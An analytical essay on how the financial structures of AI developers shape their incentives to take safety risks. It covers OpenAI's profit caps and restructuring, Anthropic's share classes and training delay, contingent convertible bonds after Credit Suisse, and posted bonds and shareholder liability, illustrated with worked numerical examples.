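OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control, because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed limit, and the nonprofit would receive anything above it. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

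OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. By 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as a single-digit multiple, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The Fletcher School at Tufts University gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its investment, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Evidence from a 2026 trial, in which the co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, also points to a much lower figure. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 gave a target of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times the investment. The target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until Microsoft had received it.

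Under the 2023 agreement, the capped claims totaled $275 billion. The nonprofit held a capped claim of about $6 billion, 100 times the value assigned to the intellectual property it had contributed, and the residual claim on anything beyond the $275 billion.

### How a cap changes the choice of plan

Suppose that shareholders in the running example can receive at most K in total, and that any excess goes to a charity with no say in how the developer behaves. The careful plan never earns more than 120, so a cap of 120 or more leaves its average value to shareholders at 100. The fast plan pays them K if it succeeds and 20 if it doesn't, which is worth ½K + 10 on average. Shareholders therefore prefer the careful plan if K is below 180. Caps below 120 reduce the value of both plans, but shareholders still prefer the careful plan until the cap falls to 20, when the plans are worth the same because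 both always earn at least that much.

The table gives the average value of the shares before any damages, with and without a debt of 80.

| Cap on shareholders' total return | Careful plan, no debt | Fast plan, no debt | Careful plan, debt of 80 | Fast plan, debt of 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 110 | 20 | 60 |
| 180 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 150 | 100 | 85 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
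| 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

With a debt of 80, no cap makes shareholders strictly prefer the careful plan. Each plan now pays them something only half the time, and success on the fast plan always pays at least as much as the good outcome on the careful one. A cap of 40 or less makes them indifferent between the two. A cap can be more effective when the debt is smaller. If the developer owed 60, for example, any cap below 80 would make shareholders prefer the careful plan.

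Who receives the excess over the cap also matters. With no debt and a cap of 150, the charity gets an average of 25 from the fast plan and nothing from the careful one. If the charity controlled the developer and cared only about its income, it would choose the fast plan. It could pay shareholders the 15 they would lose and still have 10 left.

The cap gave OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, a financial reason to take risks because the nonprofit stood to gain from very large profits. OpenAI relied on the nonprofit's duty to its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Investors had to agree that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These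 rules limited the influence of directors' own money but did not remove the nonprofit's incentive to take risks.

### Would the cap ever have mattered?

A cap of 100 times the investment discourages only gambles that could return more than that. Suppose an investor puts $1 into a start-up whose careful plan is certain to return $2. A gamble with a 1% chance of returning $1,000 is worth $10 on average without the cap but only $1 with it, so the cap makes the investor prefer the careful plan. A gamble with a 10% chance of returning $100 is also worth $10 on average, but the cap doesn't discourage it because the return never exceeds the limit.

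OpenAI's value has grown enough for even the first cap to matter. Luciano-Adams puts it at $852 billion in May 2026. Ignoring dilution from later share sales, anyone who invested when the company was worth less than $8.5 billion would have made more than 100 times their money.

The later caps were lower and would have limited returns sooner. The $852 billion valuation is about three times the total of the capped claims in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites a similar total, $272 billion, from the financial columnist Matt Levine. Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely on a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that under the old terms.

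The 20% annual increases would have weakened the caps. At that rate, $275 billion grows to $852 billion in just over six years, so the caps would keep limiting investors' returns only if OpenAI's value also grew quickly. The increases also gave the nonprofit a reason to pay investors sooner. If every capped claim rose by 20%, delaying payment by a year would put about $55 billion more ahead of the nonprofit's residual claim.

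Investors seem to have thought the profit caps mattered. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure with uncapped shares, according to The Fletcher School.

### The switch to ordinary shares

In May 2025, Altman told employees in a letter that OpenAI would replace the caps with ordinary stock (OpenAI 2025). He argued that a capped structure made sense when one AGI developer might dominate but not when there are many. This is a weak reason to remove a cap, since more competition would make enormous profits less likely, and the cap would then cost investors little. More convincingly, he also argued that OpenAI expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to serve its users.

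OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had received shares worth about $130 billion. That was 26% of the company. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at about 27%, worth $135 billion.

The next table compares what the Foundation would receive under the 2023 caps and under the new terms, in billions of dollars. It excludes the annual increases, money raised after the 2023 agreement and any extra shares the Foundation might earn.

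| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's claim under the 2023 caps | 26% of the shares |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 31 | 78 |
| 852 | 583 | 222 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 1,300 |

On these assumptions, the Foundation is better off with shares only if OpenAI is worth less than about $363 billion. Once investors reached the old caps, they gained nothing from further success. They now receive 74 cents of every extra dollar, so they have much more reason to favour a risky plan.

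The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). By the end of 2025 the warrant was worth $26.8 billion, on top of the Foundation's $140.2 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

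Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, worries that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The warrant's deadline is 2040, so a few months of extra testing would rarely decide whether it paid out. The all-or-nothing payment is a bigger problem because it rewards gambling. Suppose a foundation owns 26% of the developer in the running example and would receive another 10% if the firm reached a value of 200. Before damages, its average gain from choosing the fast plan would be 12.6 with the warrant and 2.6 without it.

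### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, and both obtained commitments about control before agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors.

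On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also states. California must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its power to appoint directors.

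These terms separate cash rights from control rights. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. Bracy presents this as a risk for investors, but it could benefit outsiders, because a foundation that had sold its shares and given up its warrant would have no financial interest in the fast plan.

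The separation is less complete in practice because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain notes that as few as two people might serve only on the Foundation's board after the first year. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares.

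OpenAI's history shows how formal control can fail. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, and Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to leave. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire him, testified that the offer made employees' threats to quit more credible. Altman returned within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged vetoing some proposed replacement directors. The attorneys general have since given the Foundation's powers more legal backing, but OpenAI still depends on its staff and investors.

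### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. Its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing instead divides cash and votes among five classes of shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Right to cash | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Full | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
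| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Full | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Holding Class N shares lets Amazon and Google share fully in Anthropic's profits without voting on how it earns them. But a partner may have influence without votes, as Microsoft's role at OpenAI shows.

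The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Their single Class T share gives them no financial reason to prefer the fast plan, but they also lose no money if they supervise the company badly.

The founders' single Class F share carries enough votes to outvote public shareholders on almost everything else, including the choice of the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks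 more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

### The convertible notes

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72 billion came from a rise in the estimated value of notes that could convert into its shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The loss is therefore weak evidence that the company was under severe financial pressure.

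Accounting rules can treat such notes as a debt whose size depends on the share price. If a note converts into shares worth $150 and their price doubles, the company records $150 more debt and a $150 loss, although it has paid nothing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and that the notes have in effect already converted.

Convertible debt can discourage gambling by giving lenders a share of any success, but notes like these no longer discourage it much. Their holders already gain from a higher share price much as shareholders do, so they have little reason to object to the fast plan. But conversion could help accident victims, because noteholders who become shareholders no longer compete with victims for Anthropic's assets.

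### Control as a substitute for a cap

A founder with control can choose the careful plan even if shareholders object. Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the company has roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders together own about a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company between them, and they can do this without losing control of the Class F share.

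In the running example, founders with 10% of the shares would lose 0.9 by choosing the careful plan, while founders with 2% would lose only 0.18. So the pledge greatly reduces what they personally lose by being careful. They might still care about the share price, since a higher price would give them more to donate.

Under the same arrangement, founders also lose little money by choosing a reckless plan. If success were worth 170, the fast plan would cost shareholders 6 in total, but founders with 2% of the shares would lose only 0.12. They might choose it if they cared more about staying ahead of their rivals than about that loss. This is a realistic concern. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to competitors if it fails to do so.

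A profit cap changes investors' incentives, while founder control limits risk-taking only if the founder already prefers the careful plan. But a controlling founder can respond to new evidence of danger, whereas the cap's designer has to forecast how much success will be worth. Founders can also consider harms too large for anyone to compensate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

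Directors' legal duties also affect risk-taking. Anthropic's directors must weigh outsiders' interests as well as shareholders'. If they gave a dollar of profit the same weight as a dollar of outside harm, they would reject the fast plan in the running example but accept it if success were worth more than 220. OpenAI's directors are not supposed to consider shareholders' profits at all when they make safety decisions. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter, provided that its directors follow it and agree on which decisions concern safety.

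A developer could combine capped profits with founder control. With no debt and a cap of 150 on shareholders' returns, a founder who chose the careful plan would have the other shareholders' support. Returns above the cap would have to go to a recipient with no influence over the company. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, all non-voting, into a Public Benefit Fund. That fund could receive the excess if the founders and directors did not control it.

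### The November 2026 training delay

Anthropic's leaders soon showed they were willing to slow down a little. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

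This went further than the prospectus had suggested. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from it that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

The delay is decent evidence that people in control of a developer will sometimes give up speed for safety. It is weaker evidence that they need special shares to do so, since the managers of an ordinary company can also postpone a project by six weeks. The cost was probably small. If the new model would have added 20% to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, six weeks without it would have cost about $1.6 billion in sales, or roughly 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that some investors were considering. A delay that cost shareholders a tenth of their money would be a better test of founder control.

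In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic, and its decision did not bind its competitors. The estimate does not measure whether six weeks of security work reduced the risk of an accident at Anthropic itself, the risk its founders control most directly.

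Many critics doubt that the founders will use their control to do much more. On 18 November, before Amodei announced the delay, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl is among those who signed. The organisers pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Its leaders could still choose to pause, as they showed in November, but they no longer promised to do so.

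## Bank bonds that convert or are written off in a crisis

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise to pause, as Anthropic did, but it can't change the terms of a bond it has sold unless the bondholders agree. Some banks have sold contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, which automatically turn into shares when a trigger occurs, usually when the bank's capital (roughly, its assets minus its debts) falls below a set level. In some versions, the bank cancels the debt instead. Holders of ordinary convertible bonds choose to convert them when the firm does well, whereas a CoCo converts without the holder's consent when the bank does badly.

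The economist Mark Flannery proposed such bonds in 2005, and regulators took them up after the 2008 financial crisis. A struggling bank finds it hard to sell new shares, partly because of debt overhang. A CoCo reduces the bank's debts without new money, so regulators hoped that bondholders would absorb losses that taxpayers might otherwise cover. Crummenerl and Koziol, in *Bank Financing with Structured Products*, recall that the bonds were proposed as "the panacea for distressed financial institutions", although few banks had issued any when the paper was written.

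### Who gains when the debt disappears

Suppose the developer in the running example owes 80, and the trigger occurs if the firm's value falls to 20. The table gives the original shareholders' average payoffs before any damages.

| What bondholders get when the firm is worth 20 | Careful plan | Fast plan | Gain from the fast plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The remaining 20 (ordinary debt) | 20 | 60 | 40 |
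| Nothing, because the firm cancels the debt | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Half the shares | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| All the shares | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Cancelling the debt makes the fast plan more attractive to shareholders because they keep the remaining 20 if the plan fails. Giving the bondholders all the shares instead removes this benefit, but shareholders still gain 40 from the fast plan. Conversion can't penalize them for failure because their shares are already worthless when the firm owes 80 and is worth 20.

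Chan and van Wijnbergen, in *Coco Design, Risk Shifting and Financial Fragility*, find the same pattern in a model of banks. More risk makes the trigger more likely but reduces the amount that passes from bondholders to shareholders when it occurs. The net effect always strengthens the incentive to shift risk when bonds are written off, but when they convert, it depends on how much the new shares dilute the old ones.

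Cancellation can also discourage shareholders from rescuing the firm. If they put in another 5 to keep it above the trigger, the firm would still owe the debt of 80 that would otherwise be cancelled.

Accident victims do slightly better if the debt disappears. If an ordinary debt of 80 ranked equally with their claim for 400, they would recover about 17 of the firm's remaining 20. If the debt had already been cancelled or converted, they would recover all 20. (Shareholders would then lose the 20 after an accident, which reduces their gain from the fast plan under cancellation from 50 to 49.)

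### Why an early trigger can help

Martynova and Perotti (2018), in *Convertible Bonds and Bank Risk-Taking*, are more optimistic because they look at what a bank does after the trigger. If the bonds convert while the bank is heavily indebted but still operating, its debt falls and it has less reason to gamble. Debt that converts only when the bank defaults does not have this effect. A CoCo may even be safer for its holders than such debt, despite ranking below it, because the bank takes less risk.

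For example, suppose success on the fast plan is worth 170 and 60 of the developer's 80 in debt is contingent. A bad quarter sets off the trigger before the developer chooses its plan.

| What happens to the 60 before the choice | Careful plan, value to original shareholders | Fast plan, value to original shareholders | Better for them |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 45 | Fast, by 25 |
| The firm cancels it | 80 | 75 | Careful, by 5 |
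| It converts into half the shares | 40 | 37.5 | Careful, by 2.5 |
| It converts into 90% of the shares | 8 | 7.5 | Careful, by 0.5 |

All three kinds of contingent debt lead the owners to prefer the careful plan, but dilution weakens that preference. Owners who had given up 90% of the shares would no longer choose the careful plan if it required extra work as unpleasant to them as losing 1. Martynova and Perotti likewise find that reducing debt discourages risk-taking and dilution encourages it. They therefore consider bonds that the bank cancels the best kind for preventing risk-taking. In an earlier draft, Martynova and Perotti (2013), dilution had the opposite effect, discouraging gambling by reducing the owners' share of large gains.

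The two pairs of economists disagree less than they seem to. Before the bad quarter, shareholders expect 45. Cancelling the bonds would raise this to 80, so shareholders would have a reason to cause the bad quarter. Converting the bonds into 90% of the shares would leave them with 8, so they would try hard to avoid it. Heavy dilution therefore makes owners more careful before the trigger, though less careful after it. For AI accidents, the added care before the trigger probably matters more, since the aim is to prevent the accident.

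If success is worth 200, shareholders would still prefer the fast plan after the debt is cut to 20, because they would get 90 from it and 80 from the careful plan. Martynova and Perotti also conclude that the bonds are no substitute for equity, which reduces risk more.

### The Credit Suisse write-off

The largest test of these bonds came on 19 March 2023, when Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all of its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a type of contingent debt that counts towards a bank's capital. Their face value was about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders normally take losses first, but they received UBS stock, as finews.asia's *Landmark Decision* notes. The owners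 therefore kept something while the bondholders got nothing, as in the running example when the firm cancels its debt.

About 3,000 investors appealed. In October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a partial decision. The bond contract allowed a write-off only after a "viability event", and the court found that none had occurred because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. State support had given the bank access to cash without directly changing its capital. The court also found no clear legal basis for the order. The government had passed an emergency rule that day to authorise it, but the court held that the rule was unconstitutional.

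The court has not decided whether to restore the bonds. Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds* reports that FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. UBS said it would also appeal and that it should owe nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025).

The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, more than three and a half years after the write-off. By then the Supreme Court had sided with the authorities in related cases. It dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). It also upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt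 Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). Legal scholars have made a similar complaint about the AT1 decision, according to *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat* (Chervet and Schank, 2026). This suggests the bondholders could lose, but bonuses differ from bonds, and the Supreme Court may still find that the write-off broke the contract.

Bondholders have had less success abroad. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected their lawsuit against Switzerland because the country had acted as a regulator, not a private market participant, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026). IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) describes two arbitration claims that other bondholders have begun under investment treaties.

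If the lower court was right, a bank can need an emergency rescue while its capital looks adequate. Martynova and Perotti predicted this kind of failure in a 2013 draft. In their model, triggers based on noisy accounting figures convert the debt too rarely, while triggers based on noisy market prices convert it too often. The Credit Suisse case is much weaker evidence on whether such bonds encourage gambling, since nobody knows how the bank would have behaved with ordinary debt.

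### A safety trigger for an AI developer's debt

A capital trigger would be even less useful for an AI developer. A company with as much cash as Anthropic could be about to cause a serious accident while its accounts showed no sign of trouble. A trigger set off by the accident itself could also come too late, because the shareholders of an indebted developer might already have lost everything.

The trigger would have to be an earlier event, such as a regulator's finding that the developer skipped required tests, or a verified serious incident that did not ruin the company. As a made-up example, suppose success is again worth 200, and a regulator has some chance of discovering the fast plan before its outcome is known. If the regulator does, all of the developer's debt converts into all of its shares, and the original shareholders get nothing.

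| Debt | Careful plan, value to shareholders | Fast plan if the regulator never finds out | Chance of discovery needed to deter the fast plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 11% |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 60 | 40 | 70 | 43% |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 67% |

A smaller debt works better because owners are penalized by losing their shares, which are worth more when the firm owes less. If the debt were tiny, the contract would amount to a rule that owners forfeit their company when the regulator catches them. The bond adds a group of investors who profit when the regulator finds a violation. With a debt of 20, these bondholders would receive a firm worth 110 on average, so they would have a strong reason to look for violations, unlike the holders of Anthropic's chip notes.

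Cancelling the debt would be a serious mistake here because it would reward the owners for getting caught. If the developer owed 80, cancelling that debt after a finding would raise the average value of its shares from 60 to 110.

Developers and their investors would not adopt this contract on their own, since together they gain 9 from the fast plan. A regulator would have to require it, much as bank regulators require capital, and would also have to stop shareholders from buying the bonds. If the same people held the shares and the bonds in the same proportions, conversion would cost them nothing.

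The regulator would need to stop the fast plan as well as convert the debt, because the former bondholders would then own a firm with no debt, and they too would gain 9 by continuing the plan.

Founder control would be another obstacle at Anthropic, because bondholders who received Class A shares could not outvote the founders. Dilution would also cost the founders little once they had given away most of their stake. A contract meant to influence them might also have to take away their controlling share.

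### Who would decide that the trigger had occurred

A regulator, or an auditor that neither side chose or paid, would have to decide whether a violation had occurred, and would need access to the developer's test records. The developer could not decide, because its shareholders would lose everything if it admitted a violation. For the same reason, the contract could not rely on the incident reports that California and New York require developers to file about themselves. The bondholders could not decide either, since they would gain from exaggerating a minor incident.

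Even an independent verifier would make mistakes. If the debt is 20 and the verifier wrongly finds a violation at 10% of careful developers, the careful plan is worth 72 to shareholders instead of 80. The verifier then has to catch more than 20% of developers on the fast plan to deter developers from choosing it. A higher bond price can offset a careful developer's average loss from false alarms, because investors who trust the developer to be careful would value the bond at 28 and pay 8 more for it at the start. But founders with most of their wealth in the company would probably not accept a 10% chance of losing it.

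A regulator might also be reluctant to hand a leading developer to its bondholders, especially if it feared a panic in financial markets. Converting a fixed part of the debt after each finding of a violation would make the decision easier, but it would weaken the penalty. The Credit Suisse litigation suggests that the contract should name the verifier and define the violation in advance. Otherwise, an authority that acts in an emergency may spend years defending its decision in court.

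### What the bond's price could reveal

The price of such a bond might warn outsiders before a finding. Suppose a debt of 20 converts into all the shares after a finding. The bond is worth 20 if investors trust the developer to follow the careful plan. If they instead suspect the fast plan and put the chance of a finding at 11%, it is worth about 30, so a rising price would be bad news about safety. If a finding cancelled the debt instead of converting it, the same suspicion would lower the price to about 18. If the debt converted into about 18% of the shares, bondholders would neither gain nor lose from a finding, and the suspicion would not change the price.

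The bond's price would give early warning only if investors could learn about the developer's safety practices before the regulator acted, perhaps from departing employees, customers' complaints or published evaluations. The price would also reflect demand for AI and guesses about whether the regulator would be willing to act, so it would be a poor trigger by itself. Martynova and Perotti's finding that noisy market triggers convert bonds too often supports this. A regulator could instead inspect the developer when the price moved unusually, so a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than the loss of the company.

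## Posted bonds, shareholder assessments and deferred pay

Conversion can take from a developer's owners only what they have invested in it, which may be very little if the developer has borrowed heavily. The law can put more of their money at stake. It could require the developer to post a bond, a sum it deposits with a regulator and loses if it causes harm. (With a surety bond, an insurer or a bank promises to pay the sum and can usually try to recover it from the firm.) It could also assess the shareholders, billing them for damages the firm can't pay. Both penalties can work even if nobody can see which plan the developer has chosen, because they depend only on whether an accident happens.

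### How borrowing undoes the penalty

In the running example, the shareholders of a debt-free developer prefer the careful plan only if an accident costs them more than 180 on top of the firm's last 20. The table shows how the 180 rises if the developer borrows and its lenders have first claim on the last 20.

| Debt | Shareholders' gain from the fast plan, before any penalty | Extra penalty after an accident that would cancel the gain |
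|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 |
| 60 | 30 | 600 |
| 80 | 40 | 800 |

Above a debt of 20, each extra dollar borrowed adds $10 to the penalty needed. This is because shareholders don't repay the lenders in full whenever the fast plan doesn't succeed, which is half the time, but they pay the penalty only one time in twenty.

With a debt of 80, the penalty has to exceed 800, twice the harm the accident does, to make shareholders prefer the careful plan. Even if they had to compensate the victims in full, they would choose the fast plan, because it would be worth 40 to them (60 minus 20 in expected compensation) and the careful plan only 20.

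Full liability would still give the original owner a reason to borrow less. Lenders who foresaw the fast plan would pay 50 for the debt, leaving the owner with 90 in total instead of 100. The owner would do better to keep the debt below 40 or accept a covenant that ruled out the fast plan. But a smaller penalty might not discourage the borrowing, and no penalty below 800 helps once the developer owes 80. A regulator that relied on posted bonds would probably have to limit borrowing too.

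The developer could also borrow the deposit. Suppose a lender provides 180 for the bond and agrees to seek repayment only from the returned deposit. After an accident, the lender loses the 180 and the shareholders lose only the firm's remaining 20. The shareholders are again better off by 9 with the fast plan, unless the lender can tell which plan the developer has chosen and charge more for the fast one.

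### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

Shavell compares two ways to deal with people who could not pay for the harm they might cause. The state can allow only those with enough assets to take part in a dangerous activity, or it can let the others make up the shortfall with insurance. In the model, people differ in their wealth and in how much they gain from the activity, and the state sees only their wealth.

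A minimum asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It also excludes some people whose gains would be greater than the harm they would be expected to cause. The best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because someone who could pay for almost all of it already has nearly the right incentives.

Compulsory insurance can exclude fewer people who should take part in an activity than a minimum asset requirement does. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs 100 and has a 10% chance of happening however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and the rest would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. Requiring at least 50 in assets deters the first group but also excludes anyone in the second group with less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs 10, which also deters the first group but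 admits anyone in the second who can afford the premium.

But insurance can be worse if care reduces the risk and insurers can't observe it. In another example, effort that costs 2.49 cuts the chance of the same accident from 15% to 10%. Someone with 50 to lose makes the effort because it saves them 2.50 on average. If the law requires enough insurance to keep poorer and less careful people out, the premium leaves this person with about 46. Being careful would then save them only about 2.3 on average, which is less than the effort costs, so they stop making it.

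For firms, Shavell favours full compulsory insurance when insurers can observe care, since a firm can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium. For AI, the choice between compulsory insurance and a minimum asset requirement therefore depends largely on how much an insurer can learn about a developer's safety practices. An asset requirement doesn't depend on that information, but it can't cover an accident that costs more than any developer owns. The case for either rule is much weaker if the only victims are customers, whom the market already partly protects.

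Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that care makes accidents less harmful, and find that a complete ban on people who couldn't pay for the harm may then be best. Some AI precautions also make accidents less harmful, such as limiting how many systems a model can control before anyone has tested it with them.

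### What happened when Texas drillers had to post bonds

Small oil and gas companies have often left their environmental damage for others to repair. In 2007, the city of Midland accused one such company, Heritage Standard, of polluting its groundwater. The state ordered a clean-up, but the company filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and left six wells for the state to plug (Texas Tribune, 2026).

A Texas law passed in 2001 required every producer to post a bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers priced these bonds according to a driller's finances and safety record. Each firm needed a bond from the date it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigned the renewal months, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with that of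 similar firms that did not yet. For environmental damage, he compared the years before and after the change.

The figures below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---:|
| Smallest fifth of firms, share leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms, share leaving the industry in a year | 7.0% to 7.1% |
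| Oil and gas output of the smallest four-fifths of firms | −5% |
| Abandoned wells per lease among firms that left | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | about −23% |
| Well blowouts | −69% |

This is strong evidence that making small firms pay for more of the damage they cause can reduce it. The result for blowouts is less certain than the others, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower had to use statewide totals. Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51%, using Louisiana, which did not change its rules, as a comparison.

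Part of the improvement came about because many of the worst small operators left and most of their production went to larger firms with better records. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from owners' fear of losing money and how much from insurers refusing to cover bad operators or charging them more.

The law had little effect on large drillers, whose violations did not change noticeably. Four-fifths of the firms had annual revenue below about $1 million, so the study is a better guide to thinly funded AI start-ups than to OpenAI or Google. Every driller can also expect to pay for plugging wells, whereas most AI developers may never cause a major accident. A bond against a rare accident has to be far larger relative to the firm's value. In the running example, a firm worth 100 has to post a bond of 180.

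Bonds can also fall far behind the costs they are meant to cover. Texas holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of a possible $37.9 billion clean-up bill, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. In January 2026, more than 11,000 abandoned wells were waiting for the state to plug them. Raising old minimums is slow. The federal government increased its minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in a state from $25,000 to $500,000, but existing operators now have until June 2027 to comply, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Bonding*.

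Firms can avoid a liability by selling it as well as by abandoning it. Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?* reports that operators are less likely to finish cleaning up wells they bought from someone else, and recommends requiring bonds from the start of a well's life. An AI developer could similarly transfer a risky model to a company with few assets. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a bond for the model, whoever owns it.

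### Sending the bill to shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman propose that shareholders pay accident victims whatever the company can't, in proportion to their shares and with no upper limit. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay for, an investor who owned 5% of the company would owe $10 million. Under the usual rule for partnerships, that investor could owe the whole $200 million if the other owners had no money.

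An important practical advantage of the proportional rule is that investors don't need to know how rich the other shareholders are. The rule would also rarely ruin a diversified investor. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of someone with $100,000 in shares, 5% of it in a company that causes uncovered damage worth five times the company's value. That investor would owe $25,000.

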